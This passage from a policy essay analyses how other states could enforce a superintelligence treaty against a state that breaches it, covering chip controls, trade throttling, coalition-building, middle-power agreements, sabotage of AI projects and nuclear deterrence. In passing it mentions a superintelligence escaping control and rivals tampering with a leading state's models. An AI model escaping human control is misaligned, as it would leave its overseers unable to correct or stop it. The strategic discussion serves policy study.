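Forecasts of that production differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* says China aims to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within about two years and 500,000 by 2030, although too many of the chips are still defective. American Affairs (2026) argues that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are already on the rise and will dramatically affect the industry by the end of the decade. Epoch AI is more doubtful, calculating that even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

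Critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say the controls have also sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls, and that its push for self-reliance began long before the chip restrictions. Both could be right, since controls might strengthen China's motive to build its own industry while taking away the tools it needs to do so.

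The most important lesson for a treaty may be that chip controls can take years to work. Denying China EUV machines from 2019 has had a large effect in the mid-2020s, but the same measure would be of little use against a state that broke the treaty and expected to finish within two years. The controls have made China's AI ambitions harder to achieve but have never made China give them up, so they provide little evidence that withholding chips could compel a government to change its mind.

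### Trade throttling

Denial can also serve as a bargaining threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the view that China will never accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to bring China into a deal that restrains both countries.

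This threat has a good chance of working on a state that is behind, because that state would also benefit from the deal. A mutual slowdown would restrain the American leader too, so China would avoid the harm from throttling and keep the gap from widening. A state already ahead would get no such benefit. It would have to give up its lead, so the threatened loss of trade would have to outweigh everything it expected to gain from that lead.

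Throttling has some advantages over a complete embargo. The remaining parties could tighten it in stages, so they could still threaten harsher restrictions, and they could relax it as soon as the leading state complied. This fits the legal rule that countermeasures should be proportionate and reversible. But gradual pressure works poorly against a fast project. In the earlier illustration, halving the growth in chips delayed a one-year goal by only about two months. Mild early restrictions would also give the leading state warning to stockpile chips before severe ones arrived.

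The threat of a cutoff would be most useful against China if it led because of better methods but still needed foreign memory, equipment or rented computing power. The United States could then slow China's progress even while trailing it. If the United States led, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have the most power to restrict its supplies, but they would also have the most to fear from American retaliation. In either case, the other parties would do better to make the threat before the leader breaches the treaty, when an offer of mutual restraint might still appeal to it.

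### When denial loses its force

Cutting off chips would matter much less to a state that could make good ones at home. The state would need the whole supply chain, including memory, packaging and a way to maintain its lithography machines, because the remaining parties could withhold anything it lacked. Neither the United States nor China has the whole chain today. China is weak in lithography and memory but relatively strong in packaging, and Epoch AI points out that export controls do not cover many of the tools for stacking chips. Huawei plans to stack chips in its AI processors from 2030 to make up for its less advanced circuits.

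AI could shorten the time needed to fill the gaps. It might design better chips, find the causes of defects, or work out how to build a lithography machine from incomplete information. History suggests that the last would be hard. IFP notes that ASML sold its first commercial immersion lithography machines, a type less advanced than EUV, in 2003. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips with much-improved versions only in 2018. Much of that time went into building and testing physical equipment, which an AI could plan better but could not skip. Automated factories could speed this up, but someone would have to build them first. So an AI lead would probably come before self-sufficiency in chips, and cutting off chips would still have some effect in the years between.

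Those years don't help if the leading state already has a model good enough for its purposes. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text), and running it takes about two. So chips that had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could, at the same efficiency, produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100, or 450 billion a day. That would be enough for 450,000 AI workers if each used a million tokens a day. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the same chips could run 45,000 workers. Refusing to sell the state more chips would not stop these workers, though outsiders could switch the existing chips off if the makers had built in a way to do so.

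## Could the other states combine to match it?

Cutting off supplies will not remove the advantage of a leading state that already has enough chips and a good enough model, but the remaining parties could try to offset that advantage by joining forces. Political scientists call this balancing, or counterbalancing. A state balances internally by building up its own strength and externally by forming alliances. The alternative is bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger state. Each government's choice between the two would depend heavily on what it expected the others to do.

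### Balancing against power or against threats

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance of power, thought that a state which accumulates too much power normally provokes the others to oppose it, a response called balancing (quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994). No world government protects states from one another, so states that let a rival become dominant would have to trust it afterwards.

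Stephen Walt revised the theory to say that states balance against threats, which depend on a state's power but also on how near it is, how well its forces are suited to attack and how aggressive it seems. This helps explain why Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War rather than with the weaker but closer Soviet Union. Breaking a superintelligence treaty would alarm other states under either theory, because it would add to the leading state's power and suggest bad intentions. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) reports Walt's view that opposition to a dominant state can lie dormant until that state does something especially threatening.

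Schweller focuses on states that join the stronger side for profit. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when France was already collapsing. If most states behave like this, small disturbances can spread quickly through the system, and one government's decision to abandon an embargo could make the embargo collapse.

Weaker states can also combine and still lose. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of ancient systems with three great powers, finds that the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. In one of its cases, China's Three Kingdoms period, Shu and Wu allied against Wei. But Wu's ruler seized territory from Shu's ruler in 219, Wei conquered Shu in 263, and the dynasty that replaced Wei conquered Wu in 280.

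### The threshold argument

After the Cold War, many scholars expected other states to balance against the United States. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that American dominance would be both durable and peaceful. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* disputes the claim about peace. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), then developed the claim about durability into a more general argument, that beyond some threshold a state meets less opposition as it grows stronger. It rests on six premises:

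1. Balance-of-power theory explains resistance to a state that is rising towards dominance. Neither the theory nor the three centuries of history behind it covers a state that is already dominant.
2. Checking a dominant state benefits all the others, including those that did nothing to help. Each is therefore tempted to free-ride, or leave the effort to somebody else.
3. Allies quarrel over who should lead, who should pay and what strategy to follow. A wider gap in power requires a larger and more united coalition.
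4. A state that tries to catch up alone must rebuild armed forces and industries that it may have designed on the assumption of the dominant state's leadership. Meanwhile the dominant state's past investment in research keeps raising the cost of competing.
5. Money spent on balancing is not available for dangers closer to home. A military build-up also alarms the neighbours, who may move closer to the dominant state.
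6. Many potential members of a coalition already benefit from their ties to the dominant state, which can threaten those benefits one country at a time.

Most of these difficulties grow with the gap in power, so at some point balancing becomes too hard to attempt. Brooks and Wohlforth don't say how large the gap must be. Ikenberry and colleagues say a state has passed that point when its overall share of capabilities puts it clearly in a class of its own and it leads in every important category. In 2006 the United States had 27.5 per cent of world output and 46 per cent of world military spending, and no coalition had formed against it.

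Some scholars replied that other states were resisting by subtler means, which they called soft balancing. Their main examples included Russia's partnerships with China and India and opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Brooks and Wohlforth examined these cases in a 2005 article and found no evidence that balancing explained them. The opposition also did not stop the invasion of Iraq.

Ikenberry and colleagues acknowledge that one modern case of a single dominant power is weak evidence for a general rule. Stuenkel (2015) had already asked whether the argument still held. On the same measures, the American share of world output is now about 26 per cent, but its share of military spending has fallen to about 37 per cent. China's economy has grown from a fifth of the size of America's to nearly two-thirds, and China has greatly expanded its navy and nuclear arsenal. These changes don't refute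 Brooks and Wohlforth, who said their conclusion would hold until the distribution of power changed fundamentally. But they do suggest that a state that has crossed a threshold can fall back below it, given about twenty years and a rival that grows faster.

### Would an AI lead cross it?

An AI lead would probably not cross the threshold at first, because a state with the best models that still depended on Taiwan for chips would not be ahead in every important category. The state would cross the threshold later if it turned its lead into faster growth and better weapons. The others could not then recover as China did, because the leading state would be growing fastest.

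AI would strengthen some of the six premises and weaken others. Catching up alone would be harder if the leader had automated its research, and allies would find it harder to agree on a strategy if the leader could read their messages. But AI seems to weaken Brooks and Wohlforth's premise that European and Asian governments would worry more about their neighbours than about a country across an ocean. Distance offers little protection against a cyberattack, and none against a superintelligence that escapes control. A government that saw its survival at stake would also put matching the leader ahead of its other spending.

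The threshold may also be lower for the United States than for China, so an AI lead of a given size might prevent a coalition against the United States but not one against China. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that NATO succeeded in balancing the Soviet Union because Soviet strength was mainly in land forces and because the United States could lead the alliance and pay more than its share. If China broke the treaty, the United States could do this again through its existing alliances. If the United States broke it, the strongest remaining party would be China, which several of the others fear, and many of them would be opposing the country that protects them.

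MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is more hopeful that rivals would cooperate. Its examples include Athens and Sparta against Persia, Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Members of such coalitions have accepted enormous costs, and the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of American output at its peak. But the list includes only coalitions that formed, and in nearly every case the enemy had already invaded another country. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence may look less clear and less external than an invading army.

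### How the leading state could split a coalition

A coalition can be fragile even when every member would benefit from it. In an invented example, ten states could join an embargo, which has an even chance of reversing the breach if at least eight join and no chance otherwise. A lasting breach would cost each state 60% of its yearly output, so an embargo with at least eight members is worth 30% of yearly output to each state. Joining costs a state 5%.

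| Other states that join | Net gain to a state from joining |
|---|---|
| Six or fewer | −5 |
| Exactly seven | +25 |
| Eight or nine | −5 |

The outcome could be an embargo with eight members and two free-riders, or no embargo at all. No state gains by joining first. MIRI sees a similar problem with monitoring, which costs most at the start, when few states share the expense and many remain outside. The burden is heaviest for small countries, which have smaller budgets and less developed intelligence services.

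In a coalition of eight, the leading state has to get only one member to leave, which it could do by paying that member a little over 25 points. If the leading state were the United States and the member's economy were the size of the Netherlands', the payment would be about one per cent of annual US output. The leading state might not have to pay anything, because a member that believed another was about to leave would expect to lose 5 points for nothing if it stayed, so it would leave too.

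The offer could be military protection, trade or AI. AI may be the cheapest for the leading state to give, since supplying a model to one more country costs little compared with developing it, while the recipient might get faster growth and better cyber defences. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) describes how a superpower could keep countries away from its rival by offering exclusive access to its AI in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity. The United Arab Emirates already has such an arrangement. According to Chatham House, which considers the country a valued partner and not a vassal, it gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure.

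In June 2026, the US government showed that it could also take access away. An export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites this as an example of the risk of depending on foreign AI. The directive was too blunt to split a coalition, because it cut off friends, rivals and Americans alike. To reward some countries and punish others, a government would need companies to be able to tell their customers apart by country, which is a fairly ordinary technical problem.

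The United States has also considered making its partners choose between its own AI initiative and competing ones. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter which said that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined in addition to Pax Silica. Brookings points out that the wording could equally cover a group with no connection to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

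Today, countries that lose access to American models can turn to Chinese ones, which are cheap, free to download and nearly as good. A treaty would remove much of that protection. If all the remaining parties had stopped building stronger AI, their models would fall further behind the leading state's every month, and only that state could offer anything better.

### An agreement for middle powers

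In 2025 Amadori and several co-authors proposed an agreement meant to overcome some of these problems. It is for middle powers, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as places that have no developer of the most advanced AI but do have some influence over how others deploy it. They would try to press the superpowers into accepting limits and inspections, which could come from a separate framework such as the draft by Scher and colleagues. The agreement has five main parts:

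- **Trade restrictions.** Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
- **Escalating penalties.** As a state's AI research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Self-defence.** Members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack, a claim with little support in existing law.
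- **Joint escalation.** The agreement would fix the penalty for each breach beforehand, and all members would impose it together.
- **A threshold for entry into force.** Nothing would take effect until the members had at least 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of world population.

The threshold addresses the fear of joining first, since an early signatory gives up almost nothing until enough others have signed. Joint escalation makes it harder for the leading state to single out one country for retaliation. Amadori and colleagues also expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually each superpower might worry that its rival would join first and leave it isolated.

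The population requirement would be harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have nearly 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the world's people. The European Union and India alone could narrowly meet both requirements. Without India, the five rich members would need several very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India would therefore matter a great deal, and it has usually preferred to deal with all the great powers. A coalition that barely reached 20 per cent of world output would still have a smaller economy than the United States.

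The proposal also depends on acting early. It acknowledges that a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and that even complete economic isolation may not stop it. This is a problem for a system of escalating penalties, because the heaviest would come when the leading state was closest to its goal and least likely to be swayed by them. According to the proposal, members would then need more extreme measures.

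Another objection is that the United States could pressure members one by one. One of the co-authors accepts that the first version does not deal with this and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. But the coalition would have to be strong enough to punish a former member that the leading state was protecting. The same co-author thinks the agreement could survive only if governments were deeply convinced of the danger, which would make them much harder to buy off.

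If one superpower broke an existing treaty, the other would already be among the remaining parties. They would also have agreed limits and, ideally, inspectors. The coalition would still need to hold together under pressure, which is difficult, but it would not have to recruit members first.

### The Vassal's Wager and Leicht's objection

A middle power with doubts about the coalition could instead side with the likely winner, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, the AI stays under control, no great war breaks out and the patron respects its ally's independence. If these conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the wager would succeed 24 per cent of the time.

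In the embargo example, eight states acting together had an even chance of success, which is clearly better than the wager's 24 per cent. But a government can count on those odds only if it expects seven others to join. If it joins and the coalition fails, it may also have lost the winner's favour. The wager also becomes more tempting as the lead grows. Once the patron is almost certain to win the race, only the other three conditions are in doubt, and the wager's chance of success rises to 34 per cent, while the coalition's chances are probably falling.

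Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that middle powers cannot control what the United States and China develop and should stop trying. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and Leicht expects American companies to ask their government for help whenever a European rule becomes burdensome. The United Nations has no real power when a major power objects. Leicht praises the plan for middle powers by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, for being honest about what its aim would require. But its members would have to stake everything with no way to back out, and any one of them could gain a great deal by defecting. Governments that are short of money and anxious about their own position are unlikely to accept this for the sake of a global mission.

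Leicht is probably right about the present, when there is no treaty and both superpowers are building. After a breach, one superpower would be on the coalition's side, and a middle power that feared permanent subordination would have selfish reasons to resist. Leicht allows that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage and might use it if the next few years went badly enough, even though doing so would be "economically suicidal". The point about defection is harder to answer, because a breach would give the leading state strong reasons to reward it.

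Forethought suggests that middle powers should bargain with the United States, which it thinks is likely to build superintelligence first. They would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support in return for guaranteed access to the best AI. To make the demand credible, they would have to be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. This would require less of them than an embargo, and each country could start alone, but it would secure them a share of the benefits without ending the breach. The threat would also be weaker under a treaty, because China would have no comparable AI to offer them if it had kept its promise not to build it.

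### Pooling capability and pooling pressure

The remaining parties could pool their AI capability and try to build systems as good as the leading state's, which would take computing power, researchers and time. Or they could pressure it by jointly refusing to trade with it or supply it. That mainly requires governments to agree and accept the losses.

| Share of world total | United States | China | Everyone else |
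|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Military spending | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| Computing power in AI clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

If the United States broke the treaty, all the other states together would have a third as much of this computing power as it had, so they would have little hope of matching an American project. If China broke it, the other states would have more than five times as much as China and could hope to match its project, at least until China's automated research outweighed their advantage in chips.

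Current spending does not suggest that middle powers will close the gap. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union opened a tender in July for up to seven very large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. The total, about $35 billion, is a twentieth of what the five companies may spend in one year. The centres will not open until about mid-2028.

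Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each counts as four B300s, that is less than 2 per cent of projected American production for 2026. The chips are also American, so the United States could restrict further supplies. South Korea produced eight of the notable AI models of 2025 listed by Epoch AI, a good result for its size, but the United States produced 59 and China 35.

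Better organisation would help a joint AI project. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. The more basic problem is that the remaining parties could match a superintelligence only by building one, which they had promised in the treaty not to do. The leader's breach might release them from that promise, but the technology would be no safer.

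Pooling pressure avoids this problem and uses resources the remaining parties already have. Countries other than the United States produce 74 per cent of world output, and countries other than China produce 83 per cent. Public authorities in the European Union alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and they could exclude the leading state's companies without building any data centres. Brookings wants European, Japanese and South Korean governments to commit part of their purchasing to a common market open to one another's suppliers. It advises middle powers against using their position in the chip supply chain as a weapon because this would invite a confrontation with Washington, but after a breach they would already be in one.

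A coalition could also offer its members benefits for staying. MIRI proposes supervised access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses of AI, with technical and financial help for poorer countries. If China had the lead, the coalition would have most of the world's chips to share. If the United States had it, the coalition would have about a quarter of the world's chips, and more than half of those would be in China. A government deciding whether to stay would then weigh a share of those chips against U.S. offers of access to the most capable AI in the world.

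## Would threats of force still be believed?

If the remaining parties cannot match the leading state or hold an embargo together, they might still threaten to disable its AI programme or to use nuclear weapons against it. A threat to the programme works only while an attack could still prevent something. A nuclear threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike and the leading state believes that a government would fire them.

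### Attacking the AI programme

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it could build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. Its proponents offer it both as a forecast of what states will do and as the safest course available.

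Delaney rebuilds the forecast as three premises, with the United States ahead and China behind. Each estimate assumes that the premises above it hold.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

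Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI development by six months or more.

Delaney sees reasons to doubt each premise. Chinese intelligence could probably follow American progress closely, but many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but their leaders might think yielding would look weak. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

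A treaty would change these odds. A government that had signed one would already take superintelligence seriously, and agreed limits would make an attack easier to justify. The leading state would also find it easier to back down if its rivals were bound by the same limits. If the probability of each of the three premises rose to 80 per cent, the combined probability would double to 51 per cent. But a leading state that had just broken the treaty would have shown how much it wanted superintelligence. If the probability of its backing down were only 30 per cent, the combined probability would fall to 19 per cent, even with the other two premises at 80.

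### What a lead does to the threat of sabotage

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's essay on MAIM points out that such a threat relies on outsiders detecting dangerous progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Prevention may no longer be possible once the leading state has trained a powerful model, because the state can keep copies of it in many places. Attackers could still destroy the chips that run the model, which are much harder to hide, but this would only reduce how much the state could use its AI, and the state could rebuild.

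The leading state could also spread its computing power over more sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that large data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money a competitor could not spare. The point about heat is good, but the one about competition is weaker under a treaty, because the remaining parties would have stopped racing. A leading state could take a year to protect its data centres and still be ahead, although construction on that scale would give the others some warning.

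Retaliation would also be a greater danger. The same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so an attack on them could look like the start of a general war. The leading state might answer with cyberattacks that the enforcers could not stop. Knowing this, its government would have more reason to doubt that the enforcers would act.

A rival might still be able to exert pressure after training by tampering with the leading state's models, or merely claiming to have done so. Delaney suggests that the United States might then hesitate to trust its AI with sensitive military work, which would make a decisive advantage harder to achieve. The leading state could test its models for tampering, but it would have to be confident in the tests before it relied on the models in a war.

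Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme. If it defies the threat, it loses the programme only if the sabotage succeeds, so it may as well defy it.

A threat of sabotage is less likely to deter the leading state when the prize is large. Suppose the prize is worth 20 points to that state, successful sabotage would waste 5 points of investment, and stopping is worth nothing. The state should then stop only if sabotage has more than an 80 per cent chance of succeeding (20 ÷ 25). If the prize is worth 60 points, the chance must be more than 92 per cent (60 ÷ 65). As the lead grows, deterring the state therefore requires sabotage that is more certain to succeed, while copying and dispersal make its success less certain.

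Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that continues its AI project. The state must spend resources on protection, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated AI research. If it continues through several increasingly serious rounds of sabotage, other states learn that it is determined to dominate them and can justify stronger measures. No one has to prove who carried out the sabotage, because the project suffers either way. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that the threat will work for some years, while states build a system of inspections to replace it.

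MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) has been compared to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. There, a superpower attacked a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons, whereas the treaty's remaining parties would be attacking a nuclear-armed state that might be stronger than all of them. The comparison fits better at an early stage, when the leading state still has ordinary weapons and its AI still needs months or years of work.

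A treaty could help preserve that early vulnerability. For readers who want the threat of sabotage to work, Delaney suggests building data centres away from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Delaney also suggests that developers stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, but weaker security would make it easier for criminals and other states to steal the models. A treaty could require remote sites and ban underground ones, so that a state that started digging would breach it before it had a superintelligence.

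Whether governments would attack depends on what they believe about AGI. According to a RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A leading state that shared these beliefs would expect the attack, but it would also place enormous value on finishing its project.

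A threat too weak to deter could still end in war. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

### How a state could lose its nuclear deterrent

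A state that cannot stop the leading state's AI programme may still be able to prevent an invasion. As long as it could answer a nuclear attack with devastating retaliation (a second-strike capability), even a much stronger rival has good reason not to attack it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroy the whole arsenal before its owner uses it, disable the systems through which leaders order a launch, or intercept the missiles in flight. They expect AI to help with all three, but think deterrence will probably survive.

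To destroy the arsenal, the attacker would have to find missile submarines in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks most radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. China and Russia also move missiles around on trucks. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors and search satellite images much faster than people can, but the defender can use cheap countermeasures such as decoys and netting over roads. The attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines and trucks at the same moment, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

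Command systems are probably most exposed to cyberattack. An intruder might delay an order to retaliate long enough to help the rest of the attack. But nuclear powers use several separate networks, some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and an attacker could not test its software on the real system without risking discovery. Retaliation might not need an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to launch missiles if its leaders were dead.

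Missile defence has to hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a weapon that arrived by sea or that agents had already hidden in the country.

The attacker needs all of these things to work together the first time. Suppose that AI gave it a 95 per cent chance of destroying every submarine, and the same chance against mobile launchers, fixed silos and the command system. If the four chances were independent, all four attacks would succeed only 81 per cent of the time. A president who ordered the attack would be risking the country's cities on a plan with a nearly one in five chance of failure, relying on a system that nobody had been able to test.

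Experts disagree about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal an attack must destroy to be worthwhile. Many academics hold that retaliation with even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be so terrible that destroying the rest would gain the attacker little. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) likewise argues that a state needs only a force that can survive and inflict unacceptable damage. American policy has long favoured limiting the damage from retaliation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leading state that took this view might threaten war more confidently, and its rivals would have to worry even about attacks that would leave them some weapons.

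Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident in deterrence if AI improves very quickly, because it then depends on whether the threatened states can adapt as fast as the leading state can turn better AI into a military advantage. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was slow to respond when the US Navy became good at tracking its submarines, though Winter-Levy thinks this never enabled the US to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in a first strike. An AI lead could open a similar gap with less warning, because rivals would notice a state filling the sea with sensors but might not notice it getting much better at analysing the data it already has.

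### Testing Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that high costs have protected nuclear arsenals at least as much as physics has. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The side with the missiles can always overwhelm the defence by building more, because the defence must spend ten dollars to counter each dollar spent on missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would need to spend only ten cents per dollar.

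The figures are illustrative, but they depend on a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale himself forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would have the advantage.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would require more than automated office work. Pimpale gives the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent, and production the other 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research, development, sales and administration free, total costs would still be about a third to a half of their present level. For a tenfold cut, production would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper, and for a hundredfold cut, about 97 to 98 per cent cheaper.

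Pimpale replies that much of the production cost is engineering and paperwork. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. In a longer post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that the price of an American interceptor could fall from about $70 million to about $3 million, a roughly 23-fold cut. The same cut would bring the interceptor in his example down to about $430,000. It would still be cheaper than the missile, but by much less.

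The example also assumes that every missile carries one warhead and that no interceptor misses. Today's American interceptors have about a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If each shot is independent, the defence needs seven interceptors per warhead to bring the chance that it gets through below half a per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of hitting, the defence needs three. According to Pimpale's longer post, a submarine's missile may carry up to eight warheads. The table shows what it would cost to stop one missile after its warheads had separated.

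| Warheads on the missile | Chance that each interceptor hits | Interceptors needed | Cost at $10 million each | Cost at $1 million each | Cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 1 | $10m | $1m | $0.1m |
| One | 55% | 7 | $70m | $7m | $0.7m |
| Eight | 90% | 24 | $240m | $24m | $2.4m |
| Eight | 55% | 56 | $560m | $56m | $5.6m |

A missile with eight warheads would cost more than a simple one, but at $100,000 an interceptor and today's accuracy, the defence would spend less than the attacker only if that missile cost more than $5.6 million. Decoys would make interception harder. The defence could avoid both problems by hitting the missile soon after launch, before the warheads and decoys separate. Pimpale proposes doing this with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, at a cost of about $20 billion. But only some of them would be within reach of any one launch, and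 a submarine that fired ten or more missiles in quick succession could use those up.

A very rich state might not need a favourable cost ratio between interceptors and warheads. China has about 600 warheads, so at seven interceptors per warhead the leading state would need 4,200. At $3 million each, they would cost $12.6 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. If each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence could not tell apart from it, the cost would rise to about $139 billion. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether AI could pick out the real warheads, and the other side would try to feed that AI misleading data.

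Pimpale also assumes that only the leading state's costs fall. The other nuclear powers' weaker AI could still make their weapons cheaper, and many of their countermeasures need no AI.

Pimpale concedes in his longer post that a defence against an intact arsenal would remain implausible. Interceptors might stop the few dozen warheads left after a nearly perfect first strike. Cheap interceptors alone would therefore not make a leading state safe from retaliation. Its government would also have to start a nuclear war and destroy almost all of its opponent's warheads in the opening minutes. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles with smaller warheads to make that choice easier by reducing the deaths from millions to perhaps tens of thousands.

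Pimpale estimates that the whole effort would take two to five years once a state had a large enough AI lead. Rivals would see much of it being built, but he doubts they could keep up, because the leading state's AI would find answers to each of their countermeasures faster than they could think of new ones. Winter-Levy and Lalwani seem more likely to be right about the first years of a lead, but Pimpale's argument is a good reason not to count on deterrence lasting for decades against a state that keeps improving faster than everyone else.

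The threatened states would respond long before the system was ready. They could build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, or let junior commanders launch them if contact with the capital failed. Each step would make retaliation more certain, but higher alert and delegated authority would also make an accidental war more likely. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to modernise and enlarge their deployed forces.

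### Could a surviving arsenal enforce a treaty?

If the other nuclear powers keep their second-strike forces, they could probably deter the leading state from invading them or overthrowing their governments. But enforcing the treaty would require compellence, which here means forcing the leading state to shut down its superintelligence or share control of it. If it refused, they would have to start a nuclear war to carry out their threat, against a state that could destroy them in return.

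In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help states get their demands met by threatening force. They studied 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one state, the challenger, demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and those without them 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent. After allowing for other factors, such as conventional strength and what was at stake, they found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. Looser definitions of success did not change this result.

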